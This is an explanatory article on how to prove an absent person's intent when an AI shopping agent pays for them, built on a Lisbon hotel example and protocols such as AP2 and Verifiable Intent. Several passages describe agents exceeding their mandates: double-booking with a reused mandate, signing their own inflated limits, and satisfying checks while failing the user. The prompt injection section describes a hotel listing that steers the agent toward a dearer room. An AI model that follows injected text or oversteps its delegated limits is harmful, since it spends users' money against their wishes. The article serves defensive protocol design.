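# What counts as evidence of human intent when no human is present at execution

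## What has to be proved when software acts for someone who is absent?

An AI agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as searching, comparing, filling in forms, booking and paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the party that acts on its requests, such as a merchant, a bank or a website, is the relying party. People have done business through employees and brokers for centuries, and a court that wanted to know a broker's instructions could call the broker as a witness. Online shops mostly dealt directly with the buyer at the screen. Payment systems were therefore built for a human who clicks "buy" on a trusted website, an assumption described in the documentation of the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open standard that Google announced in September 2025.

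A person may give an agent a task and leave, and the agent may buy or sign something hours or days later. If a dispute arises, someone has to show that the absent person wanted the act, permitted it, or is responsible for it anyway. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

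On Monday, Maya asks her software agent for a quiet hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at under 150 euros a night, and goes offline. On Wednesday, the agent books a room and pays with her card. Maya has had no direct contact with the hotel and has not seen the room, the price or the cancellation terms.

### What a person at the checkout leaves behind

*What is a Signature?* (Reed 2000) traces how English courts moved from judging a signature by its form to judging it by what it proves. A signature must be evidence of who signed, that the person meant the mark as a signature, and that the person adopts the contents of the document. A solicitor's rubber stamp on a bill passed that test. A letter that closed with "the most affectionate of mothers" failed it. Nobody doubted who had written the letter, but identifying the writer did not establish that she had meant to sign. The Model Law on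 Electronic Commerce similarly requires a method that identifies the person and indicates the person's approval. A United Nations paper describes this law as the most widely used set of criteria for treating electronic signatures like handwritten ones.

Signing also makes people pause. *The Signature in Law* lists a cautionary function, which warns the signer to take care, and a channelling function, which marks the point where an act becomes legally significant. The book cites research by the psychologist E. Y. Chou for the view that electronic signing carries a weaker sense of the signer's involvement.

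*Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures* (Mason, 2021) treats the PIN as possibly the oldest electronic signature. Entering a PIN purports to show that the person at the machine knew the number, and then allows any transaction the bank permits on the account. In a Danish case, a restaurant customer entered his PIN and approved 10,500 kroner on the display when the bill was 105. The court started from the position that he had made a binding payment, but accepted proof of the mistake and ordered repayment of the difference.

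Clicks can be even weaker evidence. An employee of the US department-store chain Dillard's denied accepting an arbitration agreement on the company's intranet. Dillard's had a record of the click, timed at 3:26:20 p.m., and the employee had been at the kiosk that day. But in 2009 the court found that the company had not shown its password procedures were effective, so the court could not conclude that the employee had more likely than not made the click. Three German courts dismissed claims over auction bids for a similar reason. The bids came from password-protected email accounts, the account holders denied sending them, and the claimants could not prove that they had.

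Presence never settled everything, but it was valuable because so much happened at once. As Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent*, a buyer in ordinary online shopping reviews the product, sees the seller, meets the terms and clicks in one sequence, and a court knows where to look for evidence. Maya gave her instruction on Monday, before there was a seller or a price to look at. The terms may have first appeared on Wednesday, on a page that only software loaded. She also lost the last chance to notice a mistake and stop.

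Maya's consent also has to last longer when an agent acts for her. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the older pattern, in which a user consents to an action and the consent ends once the action is done. An agent may turn one request into a series of smaller actions across several services. If Maya later changes her mind, her revocation may not reach every service.

### Five questions that look like one

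"Did Maya agree to this?" combines several questions, and the industry's own lists tend to run them together. Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. He says that resolving disputes over agents' payments requires knowing what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. All three concern permission. AP2's documentation does cover whether a request reflects the user's true intent, but it puts this under "authenticity", a word that more often means that a message is genuine. It helps to separate five questions.

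Proving who gave the instruction is a matter of authentication, which means showing who someone is or that a message came from the holder of a certain key. Authentication does little to prove anything else. According to Patel, proving that a linked account or device acted does not prove that its owner intended the resulting transaction.

One thing that has to be proved is what the principal authorized. Authorization is permission to do a stated thing within stated limits. Maya authorized a two-night stay in Lisbon below a certain price, so a booking at 149 euros is within the price limit even if she would have hated it.

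One thing to prove is that the user's consent was informed. Reed notes that where consumer statutes require a signature, it serves as evidence that the other side supplied the required information and that the consumer agreed. When an agent acts, the user needs to be informed about both the delegation and the deal. For the delegation, *Delegation Rights* (2026) would require the user to know which software is getting authority, what data it will see, for how long, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. Maya could know all of that and still not know that the room is nonrefundable. Patel expects this to matter in court, because the usual defence of standard terms is that the customer had a chance to read them, and that defence is weaker when the customer never visited the page. Patel also expects judges to remain reluctant to void standard terms wholesale.

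Intent, in the everyday sense, is what the principal wanted done. An agent can respect every limit and still fail to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent may satisfy a system's evaluations but fail the user who delegated the task, often in ways the user will struggle to notice.

Whom the act binds is a legal conclusion, and it can go against Maya even when the earlier answers favour her. Attribution is a legal rule that treats an act as the act of a particular person, and statutes on automated contracts already attribute some acts of software to the people who deploy it. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the law professor David Hoffman expects that in the likely disputes, principals will have "authorized the agent but not the transaction".

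### Contract law looks at the outside

A contract mostly requires that two people appear to mean it, whether or not they do. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, decided in Virginia in 1954, a landowner signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to believe he meant it. In a passage that Hoffman quotes, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that two parties have a contract when their outward signs match, whatever each of them privately meant. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that even the testimony of twenty bishops about a party's private meaning would not release that party from the usual meaning of the words, barring something like a mutual mistake. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes intent in contract law as a gatekeeper that separates enforceable commitments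 from social talk, and bases it on outward behaviour that others reasonably rely on.

Lawyers disagree about why the test looks at outward conduct. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that it is a rule of evidence. Real agreement is what counts, on this view, and courts look at conduct because they cannot trust a party's account after the deal has gone wrong. Toomey's test case is two language models that exchange an offer and an acceptance with no human intention behind them. If only outward signs mattered, the law would have to enforce that exchange, and Toomey sees no reason why it should. Hoffman largely accepts the theory and adds that *Lucy* itself also requires the buyer to have actually believed in the deal. But Hoffman thinks the example is too easy, because real agents have human principals and real suppliers ship goods in reliance on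 them. If "my agent did it, not me" were a good defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what those agents do.

The disagreement affects how much Maya's wish for a silent street matters. If only outward signs count, her private hope has no weight against a hotel that received a normal-looking booking. If the outward test exists to guard against convenient stories, a record of her wish made on Monday, before she had any reason to distort it, arguably deserves more weight than her complaint on Friday. The old cases don't fully resolve this under either view, because Zehmer's buyer watched him sign, while the hotel saw only a request from Maya's software. A court therefore has to decide how much of her Monday conduct to read into that request.

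### From wish to act

Maya's wish becomes a booking in three steps, and evidence can fail at each. First, she puts part of her wish into a spoken instruction, leaving much unsaid, such as wanting to sleep well and to get her money back if the trip falls through. Second, software turns the instruction into written limits that ordinary code can check: Lisbon, two nights, below 150 euros. Third, the agent acts.

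The user never put her hope of a refund into the instruction, so no log of her words will contain it. She did include "quiet", but a program that can compare a price with 150 has no number to compare with "quiet", so the word may be left out when the limits are drawn up. Even if the limits are perfect, the agent may ignore them at the last step. *Artificial Id* (2026) recommends a record that runs from the user's delegation through the agent's identity and authority to the tool it used and the effect it had. Such a record would cover the last step well, but it would begin too late to show whether the delegation matched her wish.

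Cryptography protects the written limits with a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from a text or file of any size. Changing one character produces a very different hash, and designers choose the function so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. Another United Nations paper explains that a digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, while the public key is widely known and lets a relying party check the result. In practice the software signs the hash, so for a message m and a hash function H, the signer computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced s for that same message. If someone changes 150 to 450 after Maya has signed, the check fails. She can sign a record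 of limits this way, called a mandate, before the purchase exists.

A successful signature check shows which key signed the text. Connecting that key to Maya takes further evidence because, as Mason stresses, the recipient cannot tell from the signature whether the key's owner authorized its use. Anyone who gets into her unlocked laptop may be able to sign with it. Mason also cites work showing that when a smart card has no screen, a compromised computer can show the user one message and have the card sign another.

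An access token is a string of characters that a service issues to software, typically after the user has logged in and agreed. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service checks that it is genuine, has not expired and covers that type of request. Maya's agent might hold one that lets it make reservations on a booking site until Friday. Anyone who holds a token of the common "bearer" kind can use it. *Artificial Id* concludes from this that possession of a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorized a particular action.

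Prompt injection is an attempt to change what an agent does by placing text in material it reads, and it doesn't require access to the keys. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing with hidden instructions that make an agent recommend it whatever the user's stated preferences. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the weakness may never have a complete fix because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one run of text, without the strict separation a database can keep between commands and data. OpenAI's safeguards include a pause for confirmation before a purchase and a mode that halts the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away, both of which require someone at the screen.

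### Five ways for the booking to go wrong

1. Someone steals Maya's private key and uses it to sign the instruction. The signature is valid, and there was no wish of hers behind it.
2. The agent spends 400 euros. Two nights under her limit come to less than 300, so anyone who holds both the limits and the bill can see the breach. The hotel may hold only the bill.
3. The room is above a nightclub. City, dates and price are all correct, and the one word Maya cared about was lost or misread on the way.
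4. The hotel's listing contains text that steers the agent from a 110-euro room to a 145-euro one. Both prices are under 150, so a check of the price limit finds nothing wrong, though Maya pays 70 euros more over two nights for a choice that the hotel made.
5. Maya gets exactly what she asked for, regrets the trip and tells her bank that she never ordered it. The bank then has a valid signature and a customer who denies having made it, which is also what it would have if a thief had taken her key.

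## How can a person sign in advance for a purchase that does not exist yet?

On Monday, before any hotel has offered her a room, Maya can sign a set of limits on the purchase, and those limits can name a key that her agent will use to sign for a particular room later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls these signed limits an open mandate. When her agent finds a room on Wednesday, it signs a closed mandate, which covers that exact transaction. The hotel and the company that holds her card details check the closed mandate against the open one before any money moves.

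The 2025 version of the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* had three mandates. An intent mandate recorded the conditions under which an agent could buy while the user was away. A cart mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact basket and price. A payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, says that this version dealt mainly with users who stayed in the session.

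Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. It has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how the user pays, each with an open and a closed form. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presented "Human Not Present" payments as a main addition, giving the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance (2026) then took over the specification and a related record from Mastercard called Verifiable Intent, and assigned both to a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. AP2's documentation still uses version 0.2. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own, so we can still only guess how a card network or a court will treat these mandates.

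### Who does what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The credential provider, for instance a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase that the user has authorized.
- The merchant sets the price, supplies the goods and checks that the agent may buy them.
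- The merchant payment processor takes the payment and checks that the payment details belong to this purchase.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

Under the specification, a language model must not run the trusted surface. A model is expected to run the shopping agent and may be used in the other three roles. Even a merchant that uses a model to talk to customers must check mandates with ordinary code, because the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker.

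The protocol separates these five roles by kind of software, but one company can fill several or all of them. The trusted surface might be a bank's app, a browser, a wallet, or a fixed part of the shopping agent's own app. Maya may therefore approve her limits in the same app whose agent drafted them.

### Monday: the limits

Maya describes the trip, and the shopping agent drafts two open mandates. The open checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the open payment mandate limits how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. AP2 also requires the agent to restate its understanding of what Maya wants it to buy. The trusted surface displays the drafts, Maya confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates before she goes offline.

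Both mandates contain the agent's public key. On Wednesday, anyone who receives a closed mandate can check that its signature came from the matching private key. This makes an open mandate safer than a bearer token, because a thief who copies Maya's open mandate from a log can't use it to buy anything without also having the agent's private key.

The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate. Without that link, someone could use the permission to pay that Maya gave for her hotel search on a different errand.

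Both mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's worked example, the open mandates last one hour and the agent signs the closed ones within twenty seconds, so the person is absent only very briefly. Maya's mandates have to last for days, and anyone who stole the agent's key could use it until they expire.

### Wednesday: the purchase

1. The agent fills a basket on the hotel's site. The hotel returns an offer, which AP2 calls a checkout, and signs it with the hotel's own key.
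2. The agent picks the open mandates that fit the offer. It writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for exactly that offer and signs both with its private key.
3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that the agent's key is the one in the open mandate and compares the payment with every limit. If everything passes, it releases a payment token, which stands in for the card details and works only for this purchase. It may involve the card network in these checks.
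4. The agent sends the token to the hotel, together with the open and closed checkout mandates. The hotel checks that the closed mandate matches the offer it signed and that the offer respects the limits. It then asks its payment processor to take the money.
5. The processor checks the payment mandates that came with the token and confirms that they refer to this offer.
6. The processor signs a payment receipt and the hotel signs a checkout receipt. Each receipt records an acceptance or a rejection.

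A buyer who is present skips the open mandates and approves the closed ones on the trusted surface. The hotel receives a closed mandate whether or not the buyer is present, but the signer differs.

The hotel can also refuse to proceed without a human. If its software does not recognise a type of limit, it must treat the check as failed, and it can return an error that sends the purchase back to the user for direct approval. A merchant may do the same when it is unsure that it can meet the user's needs, for instance because the request names no specific product. "A quiet room in Lisbon" names none, so a cautious hotel could ask Maya to approve the booking directly, and she would get no room if she stayed offline.

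### How one hash ties the records together

The agent computes h = H(C), where H is the hash function and C is the hotel's complete signed offer, including the signature. It puts h in the checkout_hash field of the closed checkout mandate and in the transaction_id field of the closed payment mandate.

If the hotel offers the room for 280 euros and later produces an offer for 380, the new text has a different hash and matches neither mandate. If someone tries to use the payment mandate for a different booking, the processor's check fails because that booking also has a different hash. The hash also lets the credential provider's records point to the offer without containing it. The provider learns the amount, the payee and h, but does not need to know which room Maya is booking.

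Hotel offers are easy to guess, though. Someone who held h could hash every likely combination of room, date and price until one matched. AP2 therefore requires a random component in the merchant's signature or, if the signature has none, in the offer itself. C includes this component, so guessing the room, date and price isn't enough to reproduce h.

Other hashes connect the rest of the file. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate the agent presented with it, so nobody can later pair the purchase with looser limits. Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate it was issued for. An investigator can trace a receipt back to the closed mandate, and from there to the hotel's offer and the limits Maya approved.

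### How the agent hides limits from the hotel

Maya's 300-euro ceiling is in her open payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider and the processor. The hotel needs only the checkout mandates. If it knew her ceiling, it could quote a price just under it. This separation protects her only partly, because AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, and a hotel that did so would receive the payment mandates too.

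AP2 also uses selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal some entries in a signed list and keep the others hidden. Say that Maya approved three hotels: Casa Azul, Casa Verde and Casa Branca. For each name n, the software picks a random value r and puts the hash H(r, n) in the signed list instead of the name. The agent keeps the names and the random values to itself.

On Wednesday the agent gives the hotel, Casa Verde, the hotel's name and the random value paired with that name. The hotel hashes the two together and finds the result in the signed list, which shows that it is an approved seller. It cannot identify the other sellers by guessing names and hashing them, because it lacks their random values. The trusted surface may also add decoy entries so that the hotel cannot count its rivals.

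An agent can't use this to get around the seller limit. The check fails if the agent reveals no entry, and the agent has no entry to reveal for a hotel Maya never approved.

### The Lisbon booking, worked through

Casa Verde offers two nights at 140 euros each, nonrefundable. In simplified form, the mandates look like this:

| | Open mandates, Monday | Closed mandates, Wednesday | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
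| Seller | Casa Azul, Casa Verde or Casa Branca | Casa Verde | Hotel and credential provider |
| Total | At most 300 euros | 280 euros | Credential provider |
| Card | Maya's credit card | The same card | Credential provider |
| Time | Expire on Friday at midnight | Wednesday, 14:10 | Hotel and credential provider |
| Agent's key | The agent's public key | A signature from the matching private key | Hotel and credential provider |
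| Purchase | Not yet known | Hash of Casa Verde's signed offer | Hotel and processor |

Every check passes. Casa Verde is on the list, 280 euros is below the 300-euro limit, the card is right, Wednesday comes before Friday, the agent's signature matches the key named in the open mandates, and both closed mandates contain the hash of the same offer. If the agent had tried to spend 400 euros, the credential provider would have refused to release the payment token.

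The word "quiet" is not in the table, and AP2 has no obvious place to put it, because none of the ten kinds of constraint in version 0.2 describes what a product is like. Two apply to the checkout and cover the sellers and the items. The other eight apply to the payment and cover its amount, payee, instrument and date, the service that initiates it, repeat purchases, a running budget, and the link to the checkout mandate.

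"Two nights" is also missing. The item constraint uses exact product identifiers, such as the stock numbers of a red shoe and a blue shoe, and Maya had none to give for a room nobody had found yet. Lisbon is covered only because all three approved hotels happen to be there. Her limit of 150 euros a night has become a limit on the whole payment, so a single night at 290 euros would pass every check in the table.

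AP2 defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, so 300 euros is written as 30000, but a short example beside that definition gives the maximum as 100.50. If one program read Maya's limit in cents and another read it in euros, the two limits would differ by a factor of a hundred.

A developer can define a new kind of constraint by giving it a name, a set of fields and a method for evaluating it. If booking sites published noise ratings, for example, a request for a "quiet" room could be written as a maximum noise rating. But software that doesn't recognise a constraint must reject the purchase, so the new constraint would be useful only at hotels that had already adopted it.

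The agent could also have searched on Monday, chosen a few rooms that looked quiet and listed their identifiers. That would narrow the purchase considerably, but the mandate would still contain only the identifiers, not the agent's reasons for choosing them, and a room above a nightclub could be on the list. The same problem arises in the documentation's example of an absent buyer, who asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A standard constraint can express the price limit, but nearness to the stage could be included only as a list of particular tickets.

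### What the evidence proves

Suppose Maya complains to her bank on Friday. Casa Verde's signature on the offer proves what the hotel promised and at what price, so the hotel can't substitute different cancellation terms. The closed mandates prove that whoever controlled the agent's key accepted that exact offer. The open mandates prove that someone approved these sellers and this ceiling, and named this agent's key, using a signing key that the hotel and the credential provider had reason to trust. The receipts prove that the hotel and the processor accepted the mandates.

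That is good evidence of authorization. If the keys were safe and the trusted surface worked correctly, Maya permitted her agent to pay this hotel up to 300 euros before Friday, and the agent stayed within those limits.

Aviv and colleagues treat an honest display as a security requirement, separate from the assumption that no language model runs the trusted surface. Both conditions are needed because, even without a language model, a faulty surface could display 300 euros and sign for 3,000, and the signature would be valid. They also define the duty to enforce limits without assuming that the limits represent what the user wanted.

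AP2's documentation treats mandates and receipts that have passed the checks as usable evidence "as to what the user, and each role saw". That is fair for a buyer who approved the closed mandate on a screen, but Maya saw only the limits. The word "nonrefundable" was in an offer that the hotel signed on Wednesday and that only her agent read. AP2's records therefore provide no evidence that any human on the buyer's side knew about that term. If Maya argues that she never agreed to lose her money on cancellation, the hotel can prove what the term was and that her agent accepted it, but whether the agent's acceptance counts as hers is a legal question.

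### When Maya does not hold the key

AP2 allows two ways to sign the open mandates. In the first, an outside issuer, such as Maya's bank, gives her wallet a credential in advance. The wallet signs with a key tied to that credential, and the hotel relies on the issuer to have chosen a wallet that signs only after the user consents. The same credential works with many agents.

In the other arrangement, the company that supplies the agent is a "trusted agent provider". It displays the limits on its own trusted surface, obtains Maya's consent and signs with its own key, typically on its own servers. Maya has no signing key. This is simpler to set up, since nobody has to issue her a credential beforehand, but every hotel and wallet has to decide whether it trusts that company. The sample open mandates in the documentation use this arrangement, as they carry the label of an agent provider's key.

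The signature then proves that the provider vouches for Maya's consent. Connecting the limits to Maya herself requires the provider's records of her login, what the screen displayed and her approval. A court could ask the provider to show that its login procedures were effective, as with Dillard's record of its employee's click. The provider would also be vouching for a permission that protects its own product, since a complaint about the purchase may be a complaint about the provider's agent.

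AP2 requires the provider to keep the signing key where the agent cannot reach it or use it without the trusted surface. Otherwise, the agent could sign its own permission, with a ceiling of 3,000 euros and any seller it chose, and every later check would pass.

If Maya falsely denies the purchase, a credential in her own wallet gives the bank stronger evidence against her, because she has to explain how her wallet came to sign. Theft is still a possible explanation.

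### The rule that the agent has to keep

An open mandate is a file that the agent still has after it books the room. On Wednesday afternoon, it could sign a closed mandate for Casa Verde at 280 euros and then another for Casa Azul at 290. Each booking would be within the 300-euro limit, and each hotel would see only its own booking. Maya would have two rooms for the same nights and a bill for 570 euros.

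AP2 handles this mainly by instructing the shopping agent. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present it again until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. The credential provider, the card network and the processor "may" refuse overlapping mandates, but the protocol does not require them to. The rule therefore binds only the agent, which is also the only participant that the designers expect a language model to run.

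The documentation sensibly suggests that ordinary code hold the agent's key, inspect each closed mandate before signing it, and store the receipts where the model cannot alter them. If the model tried to book a second room, the code would refuse to sign. But Casa Azul cannot tell from the mandates whether Maya's agent works this way.

AP2 does have the verifier keep track of repeat purchases. A user who wants a monthly delivery can set a frequency, a maximum number of purchases and a total budget. The verifier adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under that mandate and approves the payment only if the sum is within the budget. A credential provider that can keep a running total for coffee deliveries could presumably also detect a second Lisbon hotel booking. Aviv and colleagues also assign this duty to verifiers in their security requirements, which say that verifiers should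 accept several purchases under one open mandate only when its limits on recurrence and budget permit them. That seems the better rule, at least where both payments go through the same provider.

### What AP2 leaves to others

The AP2 specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. It starts once the agent has drafted the mandates, and by then "quiet" has already been left out. Maya can catch the omission only if she reads the limits on the trusted surface and notices that "quiet" isn't among them.

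AP2 also leaves dispute decisions outside its scope. An investigator must verify both closed mandates, recompute the hash of the hotel's offer and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate, but AP2 sets no rule for who then wins, how long anyone must keep the records or how one party obtains them from another. This could matter because different parties hold the records. Maya's credential provider has the payment mandate, with the amount and the hash h, while the hotel and the shopping agent have the offer with the cancellation terms. The documentation says that an automatic way to request the checkout mandate, using the hash as a reference number, would be very useful, but it doesn't define one.

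AP2 has few provisions for users who change their minds. It recommends that agents notify users and let them manage their active mandates, but the specification does not cover control from a separate wallet. If Maya cancels the trip on Tuesday but her agent never processes the cancellation, Casa Verde will still receive valid signatures and an unexpired date on Wednesday. The checks that AP2 lists for the hotel do not include whether she has withdrawn her permission, so the expiry date may be the only thing that stops the purchase.

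Version 0.2 also excludes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, though its designers think the protocol could support it. Maya's general assistant might well ask a specialist travel agent to find the room. The specialist could not sign for the room, because her open mandates name the assistant's key. The assistant could sign on the specialist's recommendation, but the mandates would not show that a second agent had chosen the hotel.

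## What other signed records of authority are there, and what does each prove?

AP2 lets an outside issuer vouch for Maya's signing key, but it also accepts limits that her agent's supplier signs for her. Verifiable Intent, a format that Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, is stricter. Its chain of signatures starts with the provider of her card credentials, and her own device has to sign the limits. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the overview of the draft specification, describes three layers:

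1. The credential provider, for instance Maya's bank, signs layer 1. It contains her email address, the last four digits of her card and the public key of her device, and it lasts about a year.
2. Maya's device signs layer 2 on Monday. It contains her limits and the agent's public key, and it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs layer 3 on Wednesday for one purchase. One half goes to the card network and the other to the hotel, both halves contain the same hash of the hotel's offer, and they last about five minutes.

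A buyer who is present needs only the first two layers. Her device signs the final basket, the signature is valid for about fifteen minutes, and no agent key appears in it.

According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper on managing the financial risk of AI agents, a verifier with the full chain checks every signature and expiry date, confirms that layer 2 contains the right hash of layer 1, and compares the purchase with the limits it has received. If every check passes, Maya's bank has good evidence that a device it had linked to her card approved these limits for this agent. The agent's supplier cannot produce that evidence without her device's key.

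The limits cover amounts, items, and approved merchants and payees. Mastercard's sample code includes five types of constraint. *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026), a post promoting a trust-scoring product, lists eight, including budget caps and limits on repeat purchases. A mandate can also describe a product by name, brand, colour and size, but Mastercard treats these fields as information for the reader, and software doesn't have to enforce them. A descriptive field that said "quiet" would not have stopped the booking, though Maya could have pointed to it afterwards.

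In Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) asks how people can know that an agent does "exactly what we asked". The overview offers only evidence that the agent acted within the scope the user delegated. It excludes dispute resolution, regulatory compliance, key management and the enrolment of credential providers. The last two exclusions matter for theft, because if a thief persuades Maya's bank to register the thief's phone as hers, every later signature from that phone will be valid.

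Verifiable Intent's limits describe the purchase but not the conditions when the agent acts, such as whether a venue is open or an account has money in it. Maya, for example, might want the agent to book only if her flight is still running. A proposal in the archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, would add such conditions to Verifiable Intent. A later revision would let other mandate formats use them too.

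### Permission in general and approval of one act

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a signature that shows, for each act, whether a human approved it. Ganesan designed it for coding agents, which often use the same passwords and tokens as the developers they work for, and modelled it on passkeys. A passkey is a key pair for one website. The private key usually stays on the user's device, which signs only after a gesture such as a fingerprint. The signature includes flags showing that someone was present and that the device verified who it was.

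An agent can't make that gesture, so Ganesan replaces the two flags with "mb", which means the agent is acting within its mandate, and "ha", which means a human approved this specific action.

Maya first signs a mandate with her passkey. It sets an expiry date and lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need fresh approval. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware where the language model cannot reach them. Before each action, the authenticator checks the mandate and then signs a record, D, containing the mandate's hash, the service's address, the action, a one-time challenge and a counter.

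For a routine action, the authenticator sets only mb. If Maya had listed nonrefundable bookings as needing approval, the authenticator would send a summary of the booking to her phone, and her passkey would sign the hash of D. Her approval would be valid only for that room, and the hotel could check both her signature and the agent's.

With mb alone, Casa Verde would know that Maya had permitted bookings of this kind. With ha, it would know that her passkey had approved this booking at 280 euros. If the summary on her phone included the word "nonrefundable", it would also have evidence about that term, which only her agent reads under AP2. But Maya would have to answer her phone on Wednesday. Ganesan also expects approval fatigue and says that only user studies can show whether people read such prompts carefully. Nobody has built the full system yet, so there are no measurements of how well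 it works.

### A mandate with a qualified signature

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) places the check at a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that every request passes through. A mandate is a record signed by the principal. It contains an identifier, the names of the principal and the agent, the permissions, the conditions on when and where they apply, the period of validity and the rules for passing the task on.

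Each permission names a tool, limits its inputs and belongs to one of three classes. When a request meets the limits, the proxy allows it if the class is "auto" and holds it until a person confirms it if the class is "confirm". The proxy refuses all other requests. It doesn't use a language model to decide.

Limits on a tool's inputs can express parts of Maya's request that the standard AP2 constraints cannot. If the booking tool has separate inputs for the city, the number of nights and the nightly rate, her mandate can require Lisbon, exactly two nights and less than 150 euros a night. The tool would need another input for "quiet".

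Racioppi wants principals to sign the mandate with a qualified electronic signature, which European Union law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. Before she can make one, the signer has to prove her identity to a supervised provider. Maya would then find it harder to falsely deny signing, because she would have to explain how someone else had used a key issued to her. The signature still doesn't settle whether the mandate legally grants authority. Racioppi modelled the mandate on the Italian contract of mandate but calls that reading "an alignment claim, not settled doctrine".

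The project is still building the system, and the qualified signatures are on its roadmap. The hotel would not need to change anything, since it would only receive a request from the proxy. That makes adoption easier, but it also leaves the evidence on Maya's side unless whoever runs the proxy hands it over.

### Checking what an organisation allows today

Suppose Maya is travelling for work at her employer's expense. Her signature on Monday's limits may be genuine, but it proves little if her employer withdrew her right to book travel the week before.

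*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the company ChainIT that keeps a central record of who may act for an organisation, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. Maya can grant her agent a narrower authority under that record. The grant stays on file permanently as proof of what she allowed and when, but nobody may treat it as proof that the authority still exists. When the agent tries to pay, software checks the organisation's current record.

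It also reserves the money before it authorizes the payment. This would prevent the double booking that AP2 relies mostly on the agent to avoid. Reserving 280 euros for Casa Verde would leave only 20 under Maya's limit, so the request for Casa Azul would fail even if both requests arrived at the same time.

After the reservation, the system issues a credential for one exact payment, and the payment platform uses it up when the money moves. Ten conditions must hold at that point, including that the authority and its status are current, any necessary approvals are present, and the payment matches the one the system evaluated. If the payee is new or the amount is higher, a person with independent authority must approve the exact transaction using a biometric check.

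These records could show that the employer permitted the booking on Wednesday, which none of the consumer designs is meant to establish. Their reliability depends on the employer, which writes the rules and has to keep the record up to date. If it forgets to remove Maya after she resigns, every check will confirm authority she no longer has.

### Proving a limit without showing it

AP2 keeps Maya's 300-euro ceiling on the payment side, where the credential provider and the processor can still see it. A zero-knowledge proof would let the agent prove that the price is within the ceiling without revealing the ceiling to anyone.

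Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a relation R(x, w) between public data x and private data w. The public part x contains the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the identifier of a policy, a one-time number and the time. The private part w contains the agent's secret key, the request, the context and attributes such as, in this example, the 300-euro ceiling. R(x, w) = 1 when four conditions hold:

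- The secret key, together with a random value, produces the agent's public identifier.
- The private request produces the public hash of the request.
- The private context produces the public hash of the context.
- The attributes, request and context satisfy the policy.

The agent proves that it knows a w that meets all four conditions. If the policy is "the price must not exceed the ceiling", a price of 280 and a ceiling of 300 satisfy it, and the verifier learns only that the policy is satisfied, not what the two numbers are. The design hides the attributes and the request but does not need to hide the policy.

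None of the four conditions requires Maya to have signed the ceiling of 300. An agent that could choose its own attributes could set it to 3,000 and produce an equally valid proof, so something else has to show that the ceiling came from her. The proof also covers only the request the agent submitted for approval. Software could get approval for one booking and then make another, and the researchers leave linking the approved request to the actual booking as an open problem.

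Their prototype took an average of 0.35 seconds to produce a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including program startup. It does not yet include the context or an explicit policy identifier.

### Internet drafts for agent tokens

Several IETF drafts describe tokens that record what a user asked an agent to do. They are individual proposals, and no working group appears to have adopted them. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

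*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) identifies an agent by a hash of its standing instructions, tools and model settings. An authorization server compares this hash with a registered one and, if they match, issues an "intent token" that lasts about five minutes. If someone has changed the standing instructions, the hashes differ and the server refuses. The token is therefore good evidence of how the agent was set up, at least if the software that computes the hash can be trusted. It contains less about Maya, whose approval appears mainly as a list of permissions and, optionally, a workflow registered with the server. The draft was due to expire in July 2026.

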